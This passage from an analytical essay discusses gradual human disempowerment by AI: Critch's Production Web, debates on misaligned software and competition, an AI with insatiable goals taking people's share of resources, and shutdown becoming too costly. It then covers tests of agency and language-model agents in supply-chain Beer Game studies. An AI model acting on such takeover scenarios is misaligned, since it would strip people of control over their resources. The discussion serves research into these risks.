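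Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. Software that is very nearly aligned could still end up far from what its owners want, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 would remain 1. This comparison assumes that small errors accumulate and that nobody corrects them, so it matters that the board has stopped meeting.

Christiano was not persuaded. He thought it was a standard case of misalignment for a system to keep its owner content from day to day while drifting further and further from what she wants, and that alignment research is meant to prevent exactly this.

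Some of this disagreement is about how to use a word, but another commenter identified a factual question behind it, namely how much effort the meetings take. If a small team can check and correct the software in a couple of days, the software was only slightly misaligned, and competition did the damage by leaving no time for even a brief check. If checking it takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training it, the software itself is the main problem.

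Christiano also doubted that owners who cared about people would lose much influence to competition. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of her income, and one who spends more on human needs reinvests 95 per cent. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, she loses less than that: her wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so she keeps 69 per cent of her original share.

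Critch worried about a faster route, in which owners who want influence might find it easiest to copy, or invest in, companies that pursue nothing but power. He thought such companies might cooperate well because their aims are simple and similar. Christiano asked why they would cooperate, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them. Critch thought that monopolies in the web could still agree to charge each other less where both gained, but the two did not settle the matter.

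Real companies make Christiano's question harder to answer. Another commenter pointed out that companies generally aim to raise the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. Alexander gives an extreme example in which a company told to maximise shareholder value kills its shareholders because other investors will take their place.

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he described as similar in many ways. One reader of both thought that each story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and would stop being plausible if people made good progress on either. That seems right about the Production Web. Christiano's questions show that competition would not be enough without misaligned software, but competition could lead owners to put up with such software, as it does in Critch's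 sequence.

### Whether people could still step in

Governments might also step in. Another commenter on Critch's post noted in 2021 that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. The commenter argued that so few major powers could bargain with one another, and that honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that they were about to die. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that two or more cultures would give up control of their technology to the point that humanity died out at 10 per cent or more this century, compared with at most about 3 per cent for a single power taking over the world. These were personal estimates, not based on a model.

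*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a related criticism of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Kasirzadeh. Such accounts assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power, and they leave out people who challenge the AI systems. This omission is serious because a gradual change gives workers, customers and officials years to object. Kulveit and colleagues do expect companies to use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and governments to use AI to prevent protests. But these are predictions about who would win such a struggle, and evidence from earlier struggles would make them more convincing.

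*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends its proposal for "A-corps", a form of company through which AI systems could control assets, against the charge that it would speed up disempowerment. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues could agree that elections would continue. They worry that people would keep formal authority but lose real authority, because politicians would no longer depend on them for taxes or labour. The oil states lend this some support, but a country with long-established elections might cope better than one that never had them.

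People may not need to control AI systems directly to be safe from them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without such direct control. For example, a country could reserve enough farmland and water for its people, whatever software ran the farms.

Such a reservation would have to withstand pressure from AI systems that wanted the land. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that even if AI makes the economy so large that people need only a tiny part of it, an AI with insatiable goals would want that part as well. In its model, institutions that rest on people's leverage protect them only while the AI's dependence on people and its losses from a conflict add up to more than the share that people need. If people need 5 per cent of resources, but the AI's dependence is worth 2 per cent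 and its losses from a conflict 1 per cent, the protection fails. Laws that remained binding after people had lost their leverage would still protect them. The argument assumes an AI with goals of its own, so it supports the remedy of changing the agents more than the view that no agent is in control.

People can also lose influence without losing it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way of restoring their influence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people might lose the means to restore it. Companies need more and more AI to keep pace with one another, people forget the skills needed to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive because livelihoods depend on them.

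A grocer whose staff no longer know how to order stock by hand can still switch off the ordering software, but her shelves may be empty within days. If her staff practised ordering by hand once a month, she could still manage without the software, but the practice would cost money that her competitors might choose not to spend.

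## Which tests identify an agent, and which candidates pass

Critch does not call competition an agent. Yet markets respond when governments interfere with them, much as the grocer's software responds to a half-empty shelf. An observer can apply at least three tests from the outside to judge whether either response comes from an agent. The intentional stance depends on what best predicts a system's behaviour, the causal test on how the system adapts, and the persistence test on what returns after a disturbance.

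### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that something has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. Treating it this way is called the intentional stance, one of three stances described in the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*. People take the physical stance towards the weather when they apply the laws of physics to it, and the design stance towards a computer when they assume it will do what it was designed to do. They take the intentional stance towards other people, animals and occasionally even thermostats when they assume these will do whatever makes sense given their beliefs and goals.

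In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But unless they also see that he wants the shares, they miss the fact that quite different movements would have placed the same order. Dennett considers this pattern objective, although it is visible only from the intentional stance, which interprets behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals.

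*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a score. The score is how much more accurately we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random. The prediction assumes whatever level of competence best fits the behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

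- A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, and its accuracy is ln(0.5) = −0.69.
- The prediction based on the goal gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50.
- The mouse's score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the two patterns are equally unlikely to happen by chance. A mouse that wandered at random would score zero.

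Things can serve a purpose by luck, which is a weakness of judging them by what they do. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug can, and an observer could predict its effect by supposing that it wanted to stop the water.

### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the rock to motivate a different test. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing what to do) if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock fails because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes, because it would probably choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

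Their simplest diagram is about another mouse, which stands on an icy floor with one square to its left and one to its right. The diagram has three boxes in a row, with an arrow from each to the next: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Above each is a box for the rule behind it: how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is, and where the cheese usually is. At first, the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3.

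An experimenter could pick the mouse up once and put it on the left. That changes a lower box on that occasion, but choosing right is still the best policy. If the experimenter instead treats the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three quarters of the time, an upper box changes. Choosing right now succeeds with probability 0.3, and a mouse that has had time to learn this should start choosing left. Kenton and colleagues would record this response with an arrow from the ice's upper box to the mouse's.

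They also check why the policy changed. If the mouse's choices stopped affecting where it ended up, it would have no reason to adjust to the position of the cheese. If it still adjusted, something other than the consequences of its choices would be driving it.

The grocer's program is not adaptive by this test, although it adjusts its orders to the stock. In a steady week the shop ends each period with its reserve of 60 tubs, and the program orders 400 + 60 − 60 = 400 more. If a broken fridge ruins 50 of the 60, the program orders 400 + 60 − 10 = 450. It applies the same rule in both cases to a different stock figure.

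Suppose the supplier starts delivering half of every order. The program orders 400 tubs, 200 arrive, and the shop sells out. With no stock left, the program orders 460, 230 arrive, and the shop sells out again. If the forecast stays at 400, the program will keep ordering 460 tubs indefinitely. A planner who knew about the short deliveries and wanted to restore the reserve would order 920.

Many forecasting programs change their rules by updating themselves from sales figures, but they fail the check on why the policy changed. Suppose the supplier ignored the orders and sent a fixed 800 tubs each time. If customers bought more, a forecasting program would still raise its orders, even though the orders no longer affected anything.

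A programmer could make the program adapt to short deliveries by having it divide each order by the share of past orders that arrived, but it might not adapt to other changes, such as larger tubs. A yes-or-no answer is therefore not very informative, and MacDermott and colleagues criticise the causal test for giving only that. They also object that somebody has to decide by hand which boxes belong in the upper row.

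### The persistence test

The persistence test is whether a pattern recovers when something disturbs its parts. People often judge animals this way, by watching whether an animal gets round an obstacle, even if they don't know exactly what it wants. A more demanding version requires the pattern to return by a new route, or to respond differently to different disturbances. For example, when a currency collapses, people keep trading by using foreign money, goods or favours instead.

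Critch's robust processes pass the recovery test almost by definition, since he picked them out by their tendency to continue. But rivers also pass it. If someone blocks a stream with boulders, the water rises until it flows downhill by another route, and an observer can predict this from gravity and the shape of the land. Recovery is therefore a reason to look for an agent, but only weak evidence that there is one.

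### The candidates for the yoghurt order

No experimenter has put the candidates for the grocer's order through these tests, so the verdicts below are judgements about a hypothetical case.

| Candidate | Intentional stance | Causal test | Persistence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder program | Passes, but its formula predicts just as well | Fails | Restores the reserve after an override, but not after short deliveries |
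| Program with its planner | Passes | Passes if the planner pays attention | Depends on who replaces the planner |
| Grocery company | Passes | Passes | Passes if its policy survives changes of staff |
| Supply chain | Separate goals for each firm predict better | Each firm passes, but the chain probably fails | Passes, because firms can replace one another |
| Market | Traders' goals predict better | Traders pass, but the market probably fails | Passes on a loose description |

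The program would pass the test if it worked out for itself that it should order 920 tubs. An AI system built on a language model, like the manager of the Stockholm café, is a more promising candidate than a fixed formula. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans are easy to test because a tester can tell them that their actions now have different effects. A tester could also tell the café's AI manager that deliveries had halved, and see whether it doubled its orders.

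If a planner notices the half-empty lorry and orders 920 tubs, the program and planner pass as a pair. But the planner would pass alone, so this does not show that the pair is an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats a group as an agent if doing so predicts its behaviour, whatever goes on inside. It draws on a method for checking whether a simple causal model preserves the relationships in a more detailed one. By that standard, an observer could model the program and planner as a single "ordering desk" if the model responded to changes in deliveries as the two of them do. The simplification would fail if the planner went on holiday and nobody else looked at the orders.

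The causal test can also mistake two agents for one. Kenton and colleagues found that their procedure treats a human and a robot assistant with the same goal as one agent, even though only the human knows exactly what she wants. If the grocer bought a program that did learn from the effects of its orders, the test might count it and the planner as one agent because both aimed to keep the shelves full. Paying the planner a bonus for reducing waste would help distinguish them, because they would then respond differently to the same change.

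The company has more ways to respond than either of them. It can telephone another supplier, raise the reserve or send someone to a wholesaler. An observer who knows that the company wants full shelves can expect one of these responses without knowing who will carry it out. List's argument that group agents are indispensable to explanation relies on successful predictions like this. The conclusion would change if the policy disappeared whenever the owner left, because the owner's goals would then explain everything that the company's goals had seemed to explain.

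To test whether the supply chain is a single agent, an observer needs a case in which the firms' interests conflict. Suppose reusable crates would save the grocer £100 a week but cost the supplier £60. A single agent that owned both ends of the chain would adopt them and gain £40. Separate firms might adopt them too, but only if the grocer paid the supplier at least £60, so the observer has to check the payments as well. If the supplier repeatedly accepted such losses without payment or any hope of it, that would be evidence that the chain was acting as a unit.

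### The invisible hand

Adam Smith's invisible hand is a metaphor for how markets coordinate people pursuing their own interests. Markets are a hard case for these tests because they have no headquarters and nobody decides for them, yet they often seem to resist interference.

Suppose shops sell 1,000 tubs of yoghurt a day at £1.50 each, and a government caps the price at £1. Suppliers now find it worthwhile to deliver only 800. If 800 customers would each pay at least £1.80 for a tub, the queue may grow until the least eager of them would pay about 80p to avoid it. Waiting then partly replaces the price the government removed. Shops may also sell smaller tubs or keep some back for friends.

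Whether the pattern has recovered depends on how one describes it. If the pattern is that 1,000 tubs reach customers, it has not recovered, because 200 are missing and queuing takes people's time without paying anyone to supply them. If the pattern is only that something determines who gets the tubs, it has recovered, but any market would pass that test. Whenever people want more yoghurt than there is, some go without, whether because of the price, the queue or not knowing the staff. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that the market is an agent.

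Trade bans are a fairer test of whether a market is an agent. Suppose a country bans yoghurt from its neighbour, and dealers in a third country start buying the yoghurt, relabelling it and selling it on. Trade has recovered by a new route, which was not guaranteed. But knowing that each dealer wants a profit is enough to predict the detour, without attributing a goal to the market. List and Pettit likewise treat talk of what "the market" demands as shorthand for what many individuals want and do.

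A defender of the invisible hand could reply that a company can also be explained through its staff, and that the market's goal is to send goods to whoever values them most. That goal predicts much of what happens in markets, so testing whether the market has it requires cases where it conflicts with the traders' goals. For example, the lorries that deliver the yoghurt pollute the air for people living along the road. A market that aimed at the most valuable use of resources should take that harm into account, but usually nothing changes until a law makes someone pay for it. The verdict would be different if deliveries regularly moved to quieter roads when no trader, customer or official had anything to gain.

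### Why thermostats pass

One can explain why a thermostat closed its switch at noon by saying that it wanted the room at 65 degrees Fahrenheit and perceived that the room was colder. If such an explanation is enough to show that a device has beliefs and goals, the intentional stance counts a great many simple devices as agents, including the grocer's program.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a further requirement, the unity condition. Under this condition, a goal helps explain behaviour only if no single mechanism covers the same cases. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those cases. They have in common that the animal wants food. A single mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, so a goal adds nothing to the explanation. The same is true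 of a program that always applies the formula forecast plus reserve minus stock. The company's telephone calls and trips to the wholesaler, however, have little in common except their purpose.

Queues, smaller tubs and smuggling all work differently, but they have a common explanation, which is that each person takes the best option still available. Their differences therefore don't make the market a better candidate than the thermostat by this condition.

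Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. On their account, a motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic form, a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva has somewhat more, because it can swim towards light, avoid threats and find a suitable place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand has none, even if the current carries it along the same path as the larva.

The causal test excludes the thermostat for a different reason. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat alone as an agent, only the thermostat together with the process that created it. They say the same about most AI systems that learn by trial and error, because these can no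 longer adapt once training has ended.

This answer also fits the grocer's program, which fails alone but passes when combined with a programmer who would rewrite the formula if deliveries changed. However, almost any tool passes when combined with an attentive enough maker, so a pass may be better evidence about the maker than about the tool.

### Where the observer draws the boundary

Widening the boundary from the program alone to the program and its programmer changed the verdict. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency can change in this way. In their view, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it encounters. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a choice the observer has to make first.

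- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling these out takes a further principle about which goals are meaningful.
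- **Adaptation.** The grocer's program is adaptive if any change in its orders counts, but not if only a change in its formula does.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their test depends on the choice of boxes. If an observer leaves a decision out of the diagram, the procedure may label its effects as decisions. Suppose the planner reacts to short deliveries by ordering 920 tubs, but the diagram includes only the orders, the deliveries and the state of the shelves. The orders would then seem to come from a program that adapts.

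Two different counts of the agents in a system can also both be accurate. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with a critic, which estimates how good each possible action is, and an actor, which uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed diagram of the system shows two agents with different goals, while a less detailed one shows a single agent.

Dennett's *True Believers* describes two views of belief that fit this dispute. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can make good guesses about. The second treats it as more like having style or talent, which is partly a matter of interpretation. Abel and colleagues' conclusion is closer to the second view, though Dennett's Martian example illustrates that a pattern can be real, and observers can miss it, even if recognising it requires interpretation.

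Abel and colleagues go further and call the observer's choices arbitrary, but their argument does not establish this. They present it as philosophical rather than as a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame, although they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible guide. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. Similarly, once two observers agree which boxes to include, the experiment with short deliveries has one result. Their question will often determine which boxes they need. A grocer who wants to know why her orders changed needs to include the planner, but a supplier who only wants to predict the next order may not need to.

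### Being an agent without being in control

An entity can pass one of these tests and still control very little. Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a system whose decisions a human can override. In their diagram, the system's choice affects the world only through another box, which contains either that choice or the human's replacement for it. The system still counts as an agent because it would take the likely overrides into account when choosing what to do.

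Suppose a manager replaces nine out of ten of the planner's orders with her own figures, whatever the planner proposed. The planner still has a reason to get every order right, because any of them might be the one that goes through. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give the planner the same score as if every order went through, even though the manager sets nine tenths of them, because the score does not depend on the size of the planner's effect. The score falls to zero only if the planner's choices cannot affect the goal at all.

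Failing a test does not show a lack of control either. A thermostat fails the causal test but still switches the heater on and off. The grocer's program also fails it, yet most of its figures lead to deliveries.

The persistence test can provide evidence about control even where it doesn't identify an agent, because if a pattern keeps coming back after someone disturbs it, that person does not fully control it. A government that caps the price of yoghurt may hold the price at £1, but who gets the tubs may then depend on who queues first. The government could gain more control over who gets them by issuing ration coupons, but it would then have to stop people from selling the coupons.

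## Who controls the ordering decisions in automated supply chains

When the grocer's software orders 300 tubs of yoghurt, the supplier has to decide how much to order from the dairy, and the dairy how much milk to buy. Each firm controls its own order in that nobody else can send it. But each order is also a response to the one before, so the amount of milk the dairy buys may depend on a stock target in a shop it has never heard of. Since the 1960s, teachers and researchers have used a game to study how such chains go wrong. They have recently begun using language models as players, which lets them change one part of a chain and see whose orders change as a result.

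### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

The Beer Game has four players, who run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player's only decision each week is how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain or, for the factory, how many to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to each other. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which storing a case costs 0.50 a week and owing one to a customer costs 1.00. The players' shared goal is to minimise the whole chain's costs.

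They usually fail because of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as demand information passes up a supply chain. Suppose that every firm wants to end each week with as much stock as it sold that week, and that deliveries arrive immediately. For months customers have bought 4 cases a week, and each firm holds 4. Then customers start buying 8. The retailer needs 8 cases to cover its sales and 8 to meet its new stock target, but already has 4, so it orders 8 + 8 − 4 = 12. The wholesaler applies the same rule to that order and orders 12 + 12 − 4 = 20, and the orders keep growing further up the chain.

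| | Before the change | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Retailer orders | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 36 | 0 |
| Factory brews | 4 | 68 | 0 |

Customers bought 4 more cases, and the factory brewed 64 more. If everyone kept to the rule, the factory would then brew nothing for five weeks while the firms used up their extra stock. Nobody did anything foolish. The rule is the one the grocer's program uses (forecast plus reserve minus stock), except that the reserve rises and falls with sales.

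The factory's manager had the authority to brew a different amount, but the 68 resulted from what three other firms did. If the wholesaler had passed on the retailer's order of 12 without raising its own stock, the distributor would have ordered 20 and the factory would have brewed 36. The wholesaler, two links away and with no authority over the factory, could therefore have nearly halved the factory's output that week.

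Delays make the swings worse. Beer that a player has ordered but not yet received is called pipeline inventory, and players who forget about it order the same beer twice. Real firms add distortions by ordering in batches, stocking up when prices are low and exaggerating their needs in a shortage. Even when experimenters removed those causes, the bullwhip effect remained, and they attributed part of it to players neglecting pipeline inventory.

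### Language models in all four seats

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a language model. Every week the model received its firm's stock, its unfilled orders and the latest incoming order. It replied with a quantity to order, which no one checked before it went through. Customers bought 4 cases a week for four weeks, then 8 a week. Long and colleagues compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in teams.

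The best set-up cut the students' average cost by 80 per cent, from 3,207 to 652 over 20 weeks. It used a very small model from the Qwen family, with a spending cap and live figures on customer demand. (The text credits Qwen-3 4B, but the detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B, so it is unclear which of the two earned the number.)

The student average is fairly easy to beat because four of the eleven teams did very badly. Long and colleagues had already excluded a twelfth team, whose costs reached 208,920. The median team's cost was 1,735. Without any help, GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142, which is a third below the student mean but worse than seven of the eleven teams. The Qwen result is more convincing, since its cost of 652 is lower than the best student team's 695.5.

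The choice of model made the most difference. The chain's costs were 7,093 with GPT-4o mini, more than twice the student average, and 70 per cent lower with GPT-5 mini. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

Long and colleagues changed the model in all four firms at once, which no single firm in a real chain could do, so their result may not mean that each firm's software controls how well that firm does. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) also changed one firm at a time, giving it a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5) and leaving weaker models from the same family in the other three. They ran each line-up 32 times.

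When the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer used the stronger model, its own costs fell, but the chain's total cost was higher than with four weak models. Jiang and colleagues think the stronger model overreacted in more sophisticated ways because it applied its extra reasoning to distorted information. Using a stronger model at the retailer, which sees real customer demand, moderately steadied orders.

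A wholesaler that bought the better software would see the savings in its own accounts and might recommend the software to everyone. The losses would appear in other firms' accounts, where nobody would connect them with the purchase. The wholesaler has some control over its own costs, but it affects the chain's costs without controlling them.

### Identical runs, different orders

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. To see how much this matters, Long and colleagues ran Qwen-3 4B through the same 25-week game 30 times, with the same customers and instructions. The average cost was 1,585 and the highest was 2,847. For GPT-5 mini, the average was 3,927 and the highest was 8,644.

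In any given week, the retailer ordered much the same amount in all 30 games, while the wholesaler's orders varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences between games also grew over the weeks, because an unusual order in week 3 leaves a firm with unusual stock in week 6.

Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It concerns how much a firm's order for the same week differs from one game to the next, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much the firm's orders swing from week to week within one game. A factory could show the ordinary effect without the agent bullwhip if it brewed very different amounts each week but repeated the same sequence every time the game restarted.

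In a further trial, customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. The orders still varied from game to game, and still varied most at the top of the chain. Because demand was constant, this variation came entirely from the models' own choices and their consequences.

A simplified mathematical model shows how little of this a firm may be able to prevent by itself. In it, each firm forecasts its sales, giving weight λ to the latest order it received, and aims to hold enough stock for θ weeks. It also makes a random error each week in setting that target. If the errors have a variance of σ², they directly add 2σ² to the variance of the firm's own orders, because the firm orders too much one week and corrects for it the next. When a customer's orders vary at random, passing them on multiplies their variance by

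Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ).

Suppose that λ is 0.2 and θ is 3. Then Γ = 1 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.6. If every firm's errors have a variance of 1, the variance of orders works out as follows:

- retailer: 2
- wholesaler: at least 2 + 2.6 × 2 = 7.2
- distributor: at least 2 + 2.6 × 7.2 = 20.7
- factory: at least 2 + 2.6 × 20.7 = 55.9

The factory's own errors account for 2 out of at least 55.9, or less than 4 per cent, so the owner would barely notice if a program that never made an error replaced the factory's software. The numbers are invented and the model allows negative orders, but the direction of the result fits what Long and colleagues saw in the games.

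They also tried a common remedy for erratic models, asking the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer. Neither 10 nor 100 answers per decision made the orders noticeably steadier. They conclude that the model had no stable ordering rule, rather than a sound rule that it occasionally failed to follow.

### What each intervention changes

If changing one part of a supply chain reliably alters what the chain does, whoever can make that change has some control over the chain. Long and colleagues tried several changes, and in a real chain different people would make them.

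| Change | Effect on the chain's cost | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the goal | 44 per cent lower for GPT-4o mini, 22 per cent higher for GPT-5 mini | Whoever writes a firm's instructions |
| Cap each firm's spending | 25 per cent lower for GPT-5 mini, 41 per cent lower for Llama 4 Maverick | Each firm's owner |
| Show every firm what customers are buying | 18 per cent lower for GPT-5 mini, 25 per cent lower for Llama 4 Maverick | The retailer, which has the figures |
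| Train one model for all four seats | 40 per cent lower for Qwen-3 4B | Someone with all four firms' cost records |
| Train a separate model for each seat | Higher than with no training | Each firm |

The original goal was to minimise total costs. The reworded goal was to minimise a weighted average of the costs of owing and storing beer, which is nearly the same thing. Long and colleagues describe the effect on advanced models as negligible, but their detailed results don't support this. Llama 4 Maverick's cost fell by about 15 per cent, while the small Qwen model's rose by 70 per cent. A person who edits one sentence can therefore greatly change the costs of four firms, but has poor control over them because they can't tell in advance whether costs will rise or fall.

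A spending cap is a guardrail, a fixed limit on what a software agent may do, and does not itself choose any orders. It matters mainly when a firm has run out of beer and its model would otherwise place an enormous order, setting off still larger orders further up the supply chain. In the 25-week games, a cap on Qwen-3 4B cut the average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of the worst game by 45 per cent. The software still chose the ordinary orders, but the people who set the cap limited the losses in a bad week.

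However, Long and colleagues knew what customers were going to buy, which a shopkeeper does not, and they set the cap at twice total customer demand. Suppose the grocer sets a cap in January at twice the year's expected sales, and a new housing estate triples them. By late summer the cap would leave the shop short of stock. Long and colleagues accept that choosing a limit is difficult when demand is uncertain, so a cap gives lasting control only to someone who keeps reviewing it.

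Long and colleagues added an orchestrator, an AI agent that could see the entire supply chain and share information with the other agents but could not place or change orders. The more advanced models did best when it shared only the current week's customer demand. GPT-4o mini did better with a five-week history and an analysis of how much demand varied, which cut its cost by 69 per cent. Sharing details of stock and pipeline inventory often made the bullwhip effect worse.

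In Jiang and colleagues' games, by contrast, sharing stock levels and backlogs steadied the orders of all four uniform line-ups, and one firm's better software no longer raised everyone else's costs. But Jiang's customers bought a random number of cases between 0 and 8 each period, and the firms knew this, whereas Long's customers suddenly doubled their purchases. It would be rash to conclude from either study that a real chain should share its stock figures.

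Both studies show that someone with no right to place orders can still change what a chain orders. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's point that real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. The researchers decided what the orchestrator would pass on in the trials, and a retailer could withhold its sales figures in a business.

Long and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many simulated games and becomes more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower costs. The four firms shared one model during training, and then each ran its own copy using only that firm's stock and order data. The average cost of a 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952, the worst fell from 2,847 to 1,353, and every order was below 100 cases. When each firm instead trained a separate model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

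Long and colleagues tried four kinds of reward, and the best results came from scoring each decision by the later costs of the firm that made it. That is also a local reward, so the success isn't proof that the chain-wide reward was responsible, though they often describe it that way. The more important difference is that in the successful version a single model learned from all four firms' experience. That model had four times as many decisions to learn from in each game. Every firm was also dealing with neighbours who ordered by the same rule, which should make them easier to anticipate. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

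Whoever trains the shared model shapes how all four firms will order before any of them has placed an order. None of the four could train it alone, because that would require access to all their accounts. A party such as a dominant buyer or a software supplier that serves the whole chain could have that access.

### Collaborating and self-interested software

Jiang and colleagues describe their models as self-interested because each one cut its own costs at the expense of the chain. But the game gave each model its own costs to minimise, so the models were partly following instructions. The instructions explain less of the other finding, that the models, like people, gave too little weight to beer that was already on its way.

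In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain*, Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2024) tried to get software to collaborate. They built a supply chain of three firms run by Google's Gemini 1.5 models and let neighbouring firms negotiate over each order.

1. Each model sees its own firm's stock, backlog and recent orders.
2. A conventional tool suggests a quantity to each firm, using either a forecast or a standard formula for an economical order size.
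3. The two suggestions become the upper and lower limits of the negotiation.
4. The models exchange proposals for three rounds and then name a final quantity.

With the smaller of the two Gemini models, negotiation halved the supply chain's costs compared with only sharing information and tools. It also reduced swings in orders by a third with the smaller model and by two thirds with the larger one.

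The models usually settled on a quantity near the average of what their tools suggested. If one tool suggests 10 cases and the other 20, the models will probably settle on 15, so whoever chose the tools has already determined much of the result. When the models did not settle near the average, the supplier tended to concede to the firm nearer the customer.

The customer's advantage looks like bargaining power, but the customer's model also spoke first and explained to the supplier's model what they were negotiating about. Letting the supplier's model speak first would show whether the advantage comes from being the customer or from opening the negotiation. If it comes from opening, the person who decided which model speaks first has more say over the quantities than either firm's model does.

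Jannelli and colleagues set the models to give nearly the same answer every time, so their results don't show how such negotiations would vary from run to run. They still want a person involved in real decisions because the models are not reliable or explainable enough.

Collaboration went much worse in a simulation in *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025). A supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer faced disruptions such as a blocked transport route. Under a fixed ordering rule, with no AI, the chain met about 11 per cent of customer demand. Dhar then had the manufacturer order on everyone's behalf, an arrangement based on the real practice of vendor-managed inventory, and the chain often met less than 5 per cent of demand. The manufacturer's warehouse filled up while the retailer, which no longer placed orders, ran out of stock.

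Dhar presents this as a paradox that emerges when intelligent agents interact, but also traces it to a flaw in the program's logic. The program had no step for sending goods on to the retailer, so it would not ship them however cooperative it was. Once Dhar added the missing step, the chain met all of its demand, and its costs were about 11 to 43 per cent higher than under the fixed rule, which had met hardly any demand.

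The AI's part in the successful version was also smaller than it sounds. One of its tasks was to set each firm's stock target, but it took the targets from a document Dhar had written, which specified 100 units for the retailer, 150 for the manufacturer and 200 for the supplier. Ordinary code performed some of the other steps in place of a language model. By the usual test of who could have made the chain act otherwise, control in this case rested mostly with Dhar.

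### Staff who override the software

None of these simulated chains has a planner who can step in before seven in the morning. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) observe that most real firms still let managers override data-driven tools, because a manager may have information the tool lacks.

Fear of mistakes is another reason. In *Believing in Analytics*, a study of price recommendations at the clothing chain Zara, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall how an unsupervised program priced thousands of products at a penny, and some small sellers lost up to £100,000.

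Firms have kept this arrangement even where software makes nearly all the decisions. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that at the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the prices and can replace them. These studies cover tools that forecast demand or calculate prices, not the language models used in the Beer Game trials, so they are better evidence about how firms divide control than about how well the newest software would handle it.

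The supermarket employees in Özdemir and Tenhiälä's study changed about a fifth of the software's orders, but that count does not show whether the changes helped. Comparing changed orders with unchanged ones can also be badly misleading.

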